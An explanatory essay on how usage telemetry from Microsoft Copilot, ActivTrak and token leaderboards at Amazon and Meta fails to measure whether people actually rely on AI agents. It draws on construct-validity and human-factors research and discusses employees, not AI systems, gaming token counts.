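# Measuring real reliance on AI agents

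## What reliance on an AI agent means and how usage data can miss it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an email account, to carry out a multi-step task for a person. The companies that sell agents and the employers that buy them mostly describe uptake by counting how many people have access, how many used the agent in the past month, and how much computing they consumed. A person relies on an agent when they hand it a task, use the result, and would find their work worse or different without the agent. Use and reliance probably rise together fairly often, but usage counts alone are not enough to establish reliance.

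A dashboard can count two people equally as active users when only one of them relies on an agent. The first, curious to see what an agent would do, asks one to plan a two-week trip to Patagonia that he never intends to take. The agent looks up flights, compares hotels and writes a daily itinerary. He skims the first page and closes the window. The second person keeps the books of a small firm. Every Friday an agent gathers the week's timesheets and prepares the invoices, and she checks the totals and sends them to clients. If the agent failed on a Thursday night, she would spend Friday typing invoices and some would go out late. The first person may even show more activity on the dashboard, since planning the trip can take more searching than preparing a dozen invoices.

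Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, describes the same problem in offices, where an employee who samples an AI assistant twice a week and one whose work the assistant has restructured both count as active users. Young cites ActivTrak, a company that monitors how office workers spend their time. It tracked more than 120,000 workers and found that 82% of the AI users among them kept using AI from one quarter to the next, while only about 2% reached a level of use consistently embedded in their work. ActivTrak also reported that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their work time in the tools. That last figure is weaker evidence of shallow use than it looks, because people hand over tasks so they can do something else. The bookkeeper, for example, spends perhaps ten minutes a week with her agent.

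### The records that agents leave

Telemetry is the record that software automatically produces about how people use it. On a Friday morning, the bookkeeper asks for the week's invoices. The agent opens the timesheet folder, looks up a client's hourly rate and writes a file. Each of these actions is a tool call. One rate is missing, so the agent stops and asks her for it. A turn is a stretch of agent work between human inputs, so everything the agent did between her request and its question is one turn. When she types the rate, a second turn begins. The connected series of turns is a session. The AI model inside the agent reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers often bill by the token. The telemetry for that morning might show one session, two turns, thirty tool calls and tens of thousands of tokens.

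None of these units has a fixed relation to reliance. A session with many turns can come from someone who has integrated the agent deeply into their job, or from someone who cannot get it to do what they want. Young concedes that the method proposed in *Adoption Telemetry* has this ambiguity. Where the software also records whether the task succeeded, an analyst can often separate the two cases, though the quality of these records varies between deployments. Even a successful task does not establish reliance, since the agent that planned the Patagonian holiday also completed its task.

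Usage logs usually don't record what happened to the agent's work. Young suggests recording one of five outcomes: the agent finished without anyone reviewing the result, a person reviewed and accepted it, a person overrode it, the agent passed the task to a human by design, or someone abandoned the task midway. This is difficult because detecting an override requires an analyst to connect something a person did later, possibly in a different program, with the agent's earlier output, and production systems often don't record that connection.

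### From access to reliance

People usually come to rely on AI in steps. AI exposure comes before any of these steps. Researchers use the term in several senses, to describe how much AI could affect a person's or an occupation's work, or how much it is in contact with that work. Exposure does not imply that anyone has handed the work over to AI.

Then the employer buys a licence, which gives people access to the agent. Some of them begin trial use, meaning they use the agent to find out what it can do, and little or nothing depends on the result. The holiday plan was trial use. So was the bookkeeper's first month, if she made the invoices herself and had the agent prepare a second set for comparison. Some people go on to use the agent repeatedly, but repetition alone is weak evidence of reliance, since a hobbyist may try every new release for a year and never send anyone anything the agent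 made. Delegation means handing an agent a task to carry out, rather than asking it for information or advice. If the bookkeeper had asked which tax rate applies to a Norwegian client and then typed the invoice herself, she would have consulted the agent without delegating anything. She relies on it once she sends out the invoices it prepared and no longer keeps Friday free to make her own.

The order is not strict. A lawyer who has never used an agent may rely on one completely for a single filing on the night of a deadline.

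Three things together distinguish reliance from earlier stages of use: a person hands over a task, uses the result and depends on the agent. Handover is the easiest to find in telemetry, because an agent that edits files or sends messages leaves a record of tool calls, but it doesn't establish reliance by itself. To detect use of the result, an observer has to check what happened next, such as whether an invoice reached a client or a file sat unopened. Dependence is harder still to detect, because it concerns what would happen if the agent failed or someone withdrew it, and a log of normal operation contains only what did happen. An outage, a cancelled licence or an experiment in which some people work without the agent can provide evidence. Otherwise, an observer can look for signs that people have arranged their work around the agent, such as a firm letting its temporary typist go. Dependence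 also varies in degree. Losing the agent might delay one person by ten minutes and cost another a week's billing.

Usage data sometimes contradicts other signs of reliance. Young describes an imagined group of workers who call on their agent less and less while it completes most tasks alone. The method in *Adoption Telemetry* would classify this pattern as decay, although successful delegation can produce it. Another imagined group calls on the agent constantly and receives good output but systematically overrides it, so usage looks healthy even though nobody has delegated any work. Young has run the method only on simulated workers and presents its thresholds as untested proposals. Both cases are therefore possibilities inferred from the logic of the records, and there is no estimate yet of how common they are in real offices.

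### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Engineers and psychologists in the field of human factors studied how people rely on machines long before AI agents existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as an operator's voluntary decision to turn it on or off. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", which they traced in many cases to false alarms. They defined "abuse" as designers or managers automating a function without regard for the people who have to work with it.

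Seven years later, Lee and See separated reliance from trust in *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which lead to actions, but other factors can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. They also note that reliance is often graded, though they mostly write about it as on or off.

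A person may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The bookkeeper could think her agent is careless but have no other way to get the invoices out by Friday. A staff survey about confidence in AI would count her as a sceptic, and a manager who used it to measure reliance would wrongly conclude that she doesn't rely on the agent.

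Whether someone's reliance is wise is a separate question, which researchers study as "appropriate reliance". Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite error by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure such errors in decisions made with AI advice. Participants over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Their reliance is appropriate when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Agreement with the AI doesn't prove they can do this, because a participant who accepts everything from a very accurate system will also do well on the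 task.

Only part of this carries over to agents at work. The experimenter knows the right answer to every question, which an employer seldom does at the time. Participants also see and judge each piece of advice, whereas people delegate to agents largely to avoid judging each step. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices. The distinction between whether someone relies on an agent and whether they should still applies outside the laboratory. The bookkeeper relies on her agent whether or not its invoices are correct, and an auditor has to establish that she relies on it before assessing whether she should.

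### What frequency and duration leave out

Information systems researchers ran into the trouble with usage counts decades ago. Burton-Jones and Straub (2006), in *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, reviewed 48 articles from 1977 to 2005 and found 14 broad measures of "system usage", including connection time, number of sessions, frequency, and whether people used the system at all. Hardly any of the articles gave a theoretical reason for their choice of measure. Results conflicted accordingly, with some studies finding that people who used a system more performed better, some that they performed worse, and some no effect.

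Burton-Jones and Straub defined usage as a user employing one or more features of a system to perform a task. They call a measure lean if it reduces the user, system and task to one quantity, such as hours. Richer measures capture how engaged the user is, which features they apply to the task, or both.

They tested the difference on accounting students who had 90 minutes to build a spreadsheet and work out the best way to finance a purchase. The exercise was an exam worth a tenth of the course grade, and 171 students returned usable questionnaires. Independent markers scored the spreadsheets. The students reported how many minutes they had spent, how absorbed they were in the work, and how much they had used features for the analysis itself, such as comparing data or testing assumptions.

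| Measure of usage | Relation to performance (standardised coefficient) | Share of differences in performance it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | −0.29 | 8.7% |
| Absorption in the work | 0.42 | 17.8% |
| Use of features central to the task | 0.47 | 21.8% |
| Absorption and feature use combined | 0.51 | 26.2% |

Heavier users of the spreadsheet did worse in the exam when use was measured in minutes, but better when it was assessed with the richer measures. Both results came from the same students in the same exam, so the choice of measure reversed the conclusion. Burton-Jones and Straub don't read much into the negative relationship, because the minutes reflected the length of the task as much as the use of the software.

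One objection is that the richer questions come close to asking students how well they did. For example, one concerns features that helped the student "derive insightful conclusions", and a student who strongly agreed was presumably pleased with the result. The researchers partly addressed this by recording the screens of 46 students and having independent coders rate the use of features from the video. With these ratings, the richer measure outperformed the simpler ones by a wider margin. The study still covers only one task, done by students in one course.

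Tokens and sessions are lean measures in this sense. Burton-Jones and Straub mention a review of 31 metrics widely used by companies, of which only two concerned usage: processor hours and hours logged per employee. A token count is similar to processor hours. It is useful to someone who has to plan capacity or pay the bill, but it leaves out the task. Burton-Jones and Straub also treat dependence on a system as different from usage of it, and warn against mistaking a proxy for the thing itself. So even a very rich description of how someone uses an agent does not show what they would do without it. This limit matters more for agents than it did for spreadsheets.

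### Construct validity

Reliance is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Analysts instead use observable proxies, such as active users, hours and tokens. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support treating a proxy as a measure of the construct.

The standard account of how to validate a test when no available criterion is fully adequate is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Psychologists usually validated a test by choosing a criterion, such as later job performance, and computing how well the scores predicted it. That works if everyone accepts the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no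 linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The correlation is enough if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures *proneness to anxiety*, there is a rival explanation. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students sweat over exams.

So Cronbach and Meehl add more evidence. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Average scores fall in a sensible order across four groups of people with different diagnoses. Scores have almost no relation to social class or vocational aims, although the ambition theory would predict one. Confidence comes from how well all these results together fit a theory of anxiety, since no single result settles the question. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory's web of expected relations a nomological network.

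They also required researchers to spell that theory out. If one person takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Similarly, a vendor who counts any completed task as reliance and a safety researcher who asks about dependence will disagree over the same chart, and more data will not help until they settle what they mean by reliance.

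*Validity* (Messick, 1989) merged the older kinds of validity into a single judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on scores. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) stressed that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test, and counted any summary of consistent behaviour as a score, including school dropout rates. By that definition, usage statistics are scores too. A monthly count of active users can be a sound basis for deciding how many servers to rent but a bad one for claiming that accountants depend on agents.

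A measure can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, a fault known as construct under-representation. Suppose a company counts only the sessions that a person starts by typing a request. If a bookkeeper sets her agent to run by itself every Friday, the company stops counting her, even though she now depends on the agent more than before.

The other main threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which a measure changes for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from job testing. A candidate who pastes the question into an AI assistant and sends back its answer may score as well as a skilled user, so the score measures the AI. With agents, token use may double because a new model writes at greater length, or because an agent got stuck and repeated the same failing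 step all night. Managers can cause it too. Young warns that staff who know their employer is measuring adoption can invoke agents often for show, without relying on them.

Cronbach and Meehl report a check that suits this last case. A test that responds to coaching has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores improve. An employer who runs a campaign for agent use could likewise check whether people handed over any invoices, reports or code differently afterwards, or whether only recorded usage rose.

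Convergent evidence is agreement among different measures of the same construct. If people whose logs contain a recurring Friday task also tell an interviewer that they have stopped doing it by hand, and their managers have stopped scheduling time for it, the three observations support one another because they come from different sources. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes this point about tests that use simulated customers to evaluate AI agents, where graders who all score the same distorted conversation can agree perfectly and all be wrong about how the agent treats real people. Similarly, two dashboards that draw on one log will agree whether or not the log reflects real reliance.

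Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track something it isn't meant to measure. For example, a reliance score should stay fairly flat in the week after a heavily advertised release, when thousands of curious people try the new version on made-up tasks. If the score jumps, it probably reflects curiosity.

Agreement with an outside criterion is the most direct kind of evidence and the hardest to get. A company could switch the agent off for a week in some randomly chosen departments and see whether the people with high reliance scores are the ones whose work falls behind. The match should not be expected to be perfect, since some people who rely on an agent keep a good fallback and would get through the week. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, a scale of attitudes to the church that was validated by comparing churchgoers with people who stay away. Finding no difference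 between the groups would have discredited the scale, but a perfect separation would also have been suspicious, since some people attend without conviction. The criterion itself can also mislead. If the company counted help desk complaints instead of late work, the results would partly reflect who tends to complain.

### Why safety work needs the distinction

People who oversee agents want to know how often agents cause harm, such as by sending a client's invoice to a competitor or deleting a folder. To calculate that rate, they should divide the number of incidents by the amount of use in which an incident could occur. (Epidemiologists call this "exposure", which is unrelated to AI exposure.) Ten thousand sessions spent planning imaginary holidays add a lot to total sessions but very little opportunity for harm, so counting them makes agents look safer without reducing the risk in real work.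 Trial use can still be harmful, since an agent with access to a live email account can do real damage the first time someone tries it. But overseers have limited time and should spend most of it where people depend on agents, because errors there end up in payments, code or medical records, and the person who might have caught them has often stopped doing the task by hand.

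## Microsoft Copilot: counting active and habitual users

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions, summarises meetings and drafts documents, and employees can also use it to run agents. Employers track its use on the Copilot Dashboard, which Young calls the most widely deployed product of its kind.

### Active users

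Microsoft defines an active Copilot user as an employee who has performed at least one intentional action with Copilot in the previous 28 days. Heather_Poulsen (2024), a community manager at Microsoft, told a customer that clicking the icon to open the Copilot pane in Word does not count as one. If Copilot writes a summary unprompted, Microsoft counts an action only when someone views the summary, for instance by expanding it.

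A prompt counts whatever its purpose, though. The sample prompts in the dashboard's documentation include "Who is the quarterback of the Seattle Seahawks?" and "How do you feel today, Copilot?" An employee who typed either one and did not use Copilot again that month would be an active user. In its admin centre, Microsoft fairly describes active users as people who "tried" a Copilot feature.

The dashboard also reports returning users, who took at least one action in both the current period and the previous one. This count excludes people who tried Copilot only once, so it separates trial use from lasting use better than the active count does. But it still includes someone who asked just two questions, a month apart, even if neither was related to work.

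When Microsoft gave Copilot to its own staff, it first tracked monthly active users because it wanted as many employees as possible to try the product. It later adopted what it calls "sticky metrics", which measure habitual use. Early-career employees experimented happily for three weeks, became less enthusiastic between the third and tenth weeks, and settled into steadier use around the eleventh. A monthly count at the end of week three would have reflected their initial enthusiasm, before it faded.

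### The five tiers

Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* defines five tiers, which analysts assign from each person's Copilot actions over the past 12 weeks. A non-user took no action, and a low user took at least one. A novice averaged at least one action a week. A habitual user used Copilot in at least 9 of the 12 weeks, and a power user also averaged 15 or more actions a week. Each person belongs to the highest tier whose conditions they meet. Microsoft publishes code for computing the tiers. In August 2026, it added a view of power users to the dashboard itself (Microsoft, 2026).

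The nine-week rule comes from research suggesting that a habit takes an average of 66 days, or about nine weeks, to form. The three spare weeks allow for holidays and other breaks. Microsoft prioritizes consistency over volume because, in its data, consistent users were more likely to keep using Copilot and used more features than people who used it heavily but irregularly.

Suppose an accountant has Copilot do the whole month-end close, reconciling the accounts and preparing the month's figures. Three closes fall within the 12 weeks, each taking a week, and she doesn't use Copilot in between. Her colleague only asks Copilot trivia questions. If each request counts as one action, the tiers are as follows.

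| Person | Active weeks out of 12 | Average actions a week | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, 1 request per close | 3 | 0.25 | Low |
| Accountant, 40 requests per close | 3 | 10 | Novice |
| Accountant, 200 requests per close | 3 | 50 | Novice |
| Colleague, 1 trivial question in each of nine weeks | 9 | 0.75 | Habitual |
| Colleague, 15 trivial questions every week | 12 | 15 | Power |

The accountant can't become a habitual user, however much work she delegates to Copilot, because she closes the books only once a month. She also drops a tier if Copilot becomes good enough to do the close from a single request. Her colleague reaches the top tier without delegating any work.

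Stricter thresholds don't solve this. For companies where most people are already power users, Microsoft suggests requiring 25 actions in each of nine weeks for the habitual tier and an average of 50 a week for the power tier. That would move the colleague down to novice, the same tier as the accountant, but someone who asked 50 trivial questions a week would still count as a power user. Microsoft's separate AI adoption score has the same weakness. According to *AI adoption category in Adoption Score*, each licence holder gets full marks for using Copilot on 12 of the past 28 days, because people who reach this level are very likely to become long-term users. The colleague would get full marks by asking five questions a day on three days a week, while the accountant would score 42 out of 100 after handing over the close for five full days.

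These people are invented, and across a large workforce the tiers probably do rise with reliance, since few employees keep using a tool for months if it doesn't help them. But the errors won't cancel out, because the tiers will tend to understate the reliance of auditors, tax specialists and budget planners, whose work comes in cycles. Microsoft's evidence for its thresholds is also about whether people keep using Copilot, not whether their work depends on it. Yet Microsoft labels a company "Full Integration" once 60% of its workforce are power users.

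### Handover, use of the result and dependence

The tiers don't measure any of the three marks of reliance. Measuring handover would require separating delegated tasks from questions, but the analyst's code uses a single total of Copilot actions, which counts a question about a quarterback the same as a request for a 30-page report. Elsewhere on the dashboard, Microsoft breaks actions down by feature, such as drafting a Word document or creating a presentation. Those figures are better evidence of handover, at least for small tasks. Microsoft also counts users of agents separately, but it includes anyone who received at least one response from an agent in 28 days.

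The dashboard gives a little evidence of whether people use what Copilot produces. Microsoft reports how many emails people sent with Copilot's help, but not how much of Copilot's wording they kept. Most of the other counts don't cover what users do after the prompt. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft explained that its figure for actions per user left out later steps such as copying a meeting summary or inserting drafted text into an email. It still recommended the figure for judging how far users "have come to rely on Copilot", which a count of requests cannot establish.

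Nothing on the dashboard measures dependence. An estimate called "Copilot assisted hours" might seem to, since it appears to describe what people would lose without Copilot. But Microsoft calculates it by multiplying recorded actions by factors from its own research, then values each hour at $72 unless the customer changes the rate. Because it comes from the same actions, it can't confirm that they mattered to anyone's work. It also carries over any error in the counts. From June 2025 to February 2026, a fault in Microsoft's software understated email drafts and email summaries, and assisted hours with them. A manager watching that chart could have seen reliance apparently fall in a department where nobody had changed anything. (All this assumes, too, that staff aren't raising their counts to please a manager.)

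### ActivTrak's measure of time

ActivTrak's monitoring software measures how long people spend in AI tools as well as how often they open them. Young's ActivTrak figures come from two studies with different samples.

The 57% figure for AI users who spend less than 1% of their working hours in the tools comes from ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), according to *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026). The ActivTrak report covers 443 million hours of work by 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies between 2023 and 2025. The 82% who kept using AI and the 2% who reached the stage ActivTrak calls workflow integration come from a separate analysis (ActivTrak, 2026), which covered 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

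The 82% is a share of people who already used AI, while the 2% is a share of all the workers, including those who never used it. The 2,369 people in that 2% make up about 4.6% of the AI users. Their number grew by 36% in a single quarter.

Even the number of AI users depends heavily on the definition of a user. *2026 State of the Workplace* counted 80% of employees as AI users, but Farris (2026), in *ActivTrak CEO*, gives 43% for the later study. AI use almost certainly didn't halve in a few months, and ActivTrak warns against comparing the later figures with any it published earlier.

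ActivTrak describes its stages in terms of delegation, but *Productivity Lab Findings* (Altemus, 2026) shows that ActivTrak assigns people to them by frequency and "dwell time", meaning active, focused time inside an AI application.

| Stage | ActivTrak's description | How ActivTrak assigns it | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistance | People ask AI for information but don't delegate work | Sporadic use, or regular use with dwell time of 10% or less | 26.8% |
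| Task execution | AI drafts or completes routine tasks, and people check and finish everything | Daily use with moderate dwell time, or fewer daily interactions | 13.9% |
| Workflow integration | AI works across several steps, while people set the goal and approve the results | Very frequent daily use, dwell time above 10% and frequent interactions | 2.0% |

The description in the last row doesn't match the measurement, because setting a goal and approving a result take little time. The bookkeeper's ten minutes a week are about 0.4% of a 40-hour week, which would put her in the 57% in the first study and the research-assistance stage in the second, among people who supposedly don't delegate work at all. But an employee who chats with an AI for an hour a day could reach workflow integration while doing every task personally. So the 2% may be a reasonable estimate of how many people work intensively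 inside AI tools, but not of how many rely on agents.

ActivTrak's executives also overstate what the retention figures show. Farris, the company's chief executive, writes that almost nobody who "goes deep" with AI comes back. Yet only about 70% of people at the workflow-integration stage were still there three months later. The rest had dropped to a lower stage or stopped. If that rate held for a year and nobody returned, about a quarter of the original group would remain at that stage. Some of those who left may have learned to delegate more and watch less, but dwell time can't distinguish them from people who gave up.

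ActivTrak offers customers a dashboard for measuring AI adoption, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that most AI use is shallow and poorly understood. That interest is a reason to examine its choice to measure time in applications, which monitoring software records well, but it is no reason to think ActivTrak miscounted.

ActivTrak came closer to measuring whether people handed work over when it compared the activity of 10,584 employees in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time on email rose by 104%, time on chat and messaging rose by 145%, and no category of work shrank. If these employees had delegated much of their email, we might expect them to spend less time on it. But there was no comparison group, so the rise could reflect busier jobs or a change in what the software recorded. People who save time on each email may also write more of them.

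### Young's five stages

With "adoption telemetry", Young tries to get more from usage logs than a count of activity. The scheme is called NANTE, after its stages Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. The idea that people pass through stages, and need different help depending on where they get stuck, is adapted from change management, the business discipline concerned with how organisations adopt new ways of working.

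The calculation needs a log of each use of the agent, the session it belonged to, the number of turns in that session and whether the task succeeded. It also needs a list of everyone with access, since people who never try the agent leave nothing in the log. Young proposes these thresholds:

| Stage | Question | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Does the person know the agent exists and applies to them? | Has access but no qualifying activity |
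| Attempt | Have they tried it? | First use |
| Navigate | Has trial use become recurring use? | Active in at least 3 different weeks |
| Transform | Has the shape of their work changed? | At least 6 active weeks, 60% of sessions with 12 or more turns, and 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Would withdrawing the agent disrupt their output? | Meets the Transform thresholds and is active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

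The success threshold improves on Microsoft's tiers by excluding people who use an agent constantly but mostly fail. The last question is also about dependence, which neither Microsoft nor ActivTrak tries to measure, but its threshold is another measure of regularity.

The stages that the accountant and her colleague reach depend partly on how long their sessions are. Young intends the results only for groups of at least 50, but the software first places each person in a stage. After one quarter, the accountant has three active weeks and is at Navigate. After six months, she has six and could reach Transform if her sessions are long. If she hands over each close in a single request, her sessions will be short and she stays at Navigate. She can't reach Embed either way because she is active in fewer than a quarter of the weeks, even though losing the agent at month-end would badly disrupt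 her output. Her colleague is also at Navigate if he asks each trivial question in a new session. If he asks all 15 in one long session each week, and the software marks the answers as successes, he qualifies for Embed.

Young notes that exports from office assistants such as Copilot usually lack task outcomes, so an employer couldn't calculate the Transform stage from them. Systems built specifically as agents are more likely to record the data the scheme needs.

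### Testing the stages on simulated workers

Young tested the scheme on six simulated groups, each with 167 workers observed over 149 days. One group was healthy and the other five had built-in problems, such as many people never trying the agent or a few enthusiasts accounting for most of the activity. Young wrote down the correct diagnosis for each group before running the software, which then had to recover it from the logs and the list of people with access.

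The software got all six right. The most useful comparison was between the healthy group and one whose members used the agent regularly but never for anything deep. At least 98% of each group reached recurring use, so a count of active users would have shown little difference between them. But 25.1% of the healthy group reached Transform or Embed, compared with none of the shallow group. The software also separated the shallow group from one that attempted long tasks and usually failed. In both groups, 99.4% of members were at Navigate, but the success rate was 69.6% for the shallow group and 34.5% for the group attempting long tasks.

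The simulation shows that a program can calculate the stages from ordinary logs and tell these six patterns apart. Young concedes that it doesn't show the stages mean what their names suggest. Young developed the simulated workers and the thresholds together, so the test shows that the scheme can find the problems it was designed to find. The simulated workers had no real work to do, such as sending invoices or closing accounts, so the simulation couldn't test whether a person at the Embed stage would be worse off without the agent.

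Each simulated group also had only one problem, whereas a real department may have several, along with staff turnover and a reorganisation halfway through. Young's threshold for calling a group "failing" also depends on outside data of doubtful relevance. Because ActivTrak found only 2% of workers at workflow integration, Young treats low progress beyond Navigate as normal and calls a group "failing" only if less than 1% move on. But ActivTrak's 2% describes people who spend a lot of time in AI applications, which isn't what Transform is supposed to capture.

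Validation would need logs from real deployments, together with outcomes observed independently of them. Young proposes classifying groups first and then following them for several quarters to see whether those at Transform or Embed keep their new ways of working. The thresholds could then be moved to the points where outcomes change. Young considers it a stronger test to check whether each kind of problem responds best to the remedy the scheme assigns it. For example, the scheme recommends redesigning the workflow for a group stuck in shallow use. If giving such groups more licences worked equally well, the diagnosis would not have helped choose the remedy.

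Neither test shows whether people depend on the agent, because they can keep a new routine they could easily give up. Answering the question attached to Embed would take an outage or a planned switch-off that covers some month-ends. Otherwise, the accountant would again look like someone who hardly needs the agent.

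## Amazon's token leaderboard: when employees are judged by AI use

In early 2026, some Amazon employees used AI to climb a ranking. Inferring reliance from Microsoft's tiers or Young's stages requires assuming that employees use AI to help with their work.

### The rise and closure of KiroRank

Kiro is an AI tool for software development that Amazon introduced in July 2025. Employees later built KiroRank, a dashboard that ranked their colleagues by how much they used Kiro. Employees could also earn badges that appeared beside their names in the staff directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*,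 which draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

On 12 May, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon employees were running agents on needless tasks to raise their token counts. Some used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can deploy code, sort email and work in apps like Slack. Silicon Valley already called this practice "tokenmaxxing", which *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) defines as using as many tokens as possible to win recognition from managers and colleagues.

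Officially, the numbers did not count in performance reviews, but one employee told the *Financial Times* that managers looked at them anyway. Another told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. The employee described automating prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, so they show that people padded their counts but not how much of Amazon's token use was padding.

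Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). It announced internally that the project had met its goal because "so many people" had become familiar with AI tools. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost, and remarks by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, largely supported them. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* quotes him as telling staff that the leaderboard began with "good intentions" but that people had inflated their token use at Amazon's expense. He asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

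Amazon publicly described KiroRank as an unapproved beta project and said that it neither requires teams to use AI tools nor tracks their usage, apart from measuring tokens to understand costs. That is hard to reconcile with the reported 80% target, and even harder to reconcile with a memo to engineers that Amazon published on 27 October. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) acknowledges that Amazon has in some cases used token counts and adoption of AI tools as stand-ins for long-term results, which take time to appear and are hard to isolate. Terkowitz calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns against making them targets, but still considers them appropriate, "with care and judgement", for engineers thinking about their careers. Because the memo does not specify whether managers use the metrics in formal reviews or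 promotions, as Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, ambitious engineers would probably still monitor their token counts.

### Meta's leaderboard and the spending caps

An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is an average of more than 700 million tokens each, far more text than anyone could read in a month. Meta's leaderboard came down in April after the press reported on it.

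Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended the thinking behind it, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. This may well be true of that engineer. But Bosworth chose an outstanding engineer first and then looked at his spending, so the example doesn't show whether other employees who spend heavily on tokens are also productive.

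Other companies had begun to worry about their AI bills. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool, Quartz reported in June. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was "very hard to draw a line" from its usage statistics to more useful features for customers, according to PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley's Biggest Spenders*. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 17 June 2026) reported that AT&T had started limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and listed Meta and Walmart among the companies curbing AI use. In mid-May, Microsoft had begun cancelling most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and was moving the engineers who used it to a GitHub Copilot tool.

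Caps distort the count in the opposite direction from leaderboards. If two Uber engineers both reach $1,500, one may have just finished the month's work while the other has ten tasks waiting, but their records look the same. Spending can also fall without people delegating less. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that by August Uber had lowered its cost per token. The same work would therefore have cost less. A Microsoft engineer who switched tools would disappear from the Claude Code figures but might still delegate as much as before.

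A cap on AI use could still provide evidence of dependence if someone watched what happened when people reached it. An engineer who then misses a deadline or asks for a bigger allowance probably depended on the agent more than one who carries on as before.

### Goodhart's law and three causes of high token use

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Token counts are a clear case because people can produce tokens without producing anything else. Someone's total can be written as:

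total tokens = (real tasks delegated × tokens per task) + tokens spent only to raise the count

Suppose three developers each use 40 million tokens in a month.

| Developer | Real tasks delegated | Tokens per task | Tokens spent only to raise the count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates a lot of work | 20 | 2 million | 0 | 40 million |
| Prompts wastefully | 5 | 8 million | 0 | 40 million |
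| Pads the count | 5 | 2 million | 30 million | 40 million |

A leaderboard would rank all three equally, although one delegates four times as much work as either of the others. Analysing the totals more cleverly would not help, because each total is one number that depends on three unknowns. An efficient developer who delegated the same 20 tasks at half a million tokens each would use only 10 million tokens and rank last. In a similar example from Mousicos, one employee runs agents through a mailbox all day just to sort it, while another builds an agent that sorts, prioritises and answers messages with fewer tokens.

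When employees aren't ranked by tokens, their token count is a by-product of their work. Some waste more than others, but few have a reason to inflate their count, so people who delegate more to agents tend to use more tokens. Once the count earns a badge or a manager's approval, people who want a higher count look for the easiest way to get one. Running a script that sends prompts overnight is easier than delegating another real task, which requires finding something suitable, explaining it and checking the result. The people who care most about the ranking therefore have good reason to inflate their count, which makes a high rank poor evidence that someone relies on agents.

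High token use per task may come from waste, a difficult task, or a developer who is new to the tool. An employer can't tell which without knowing what each task was and what happened to the result.

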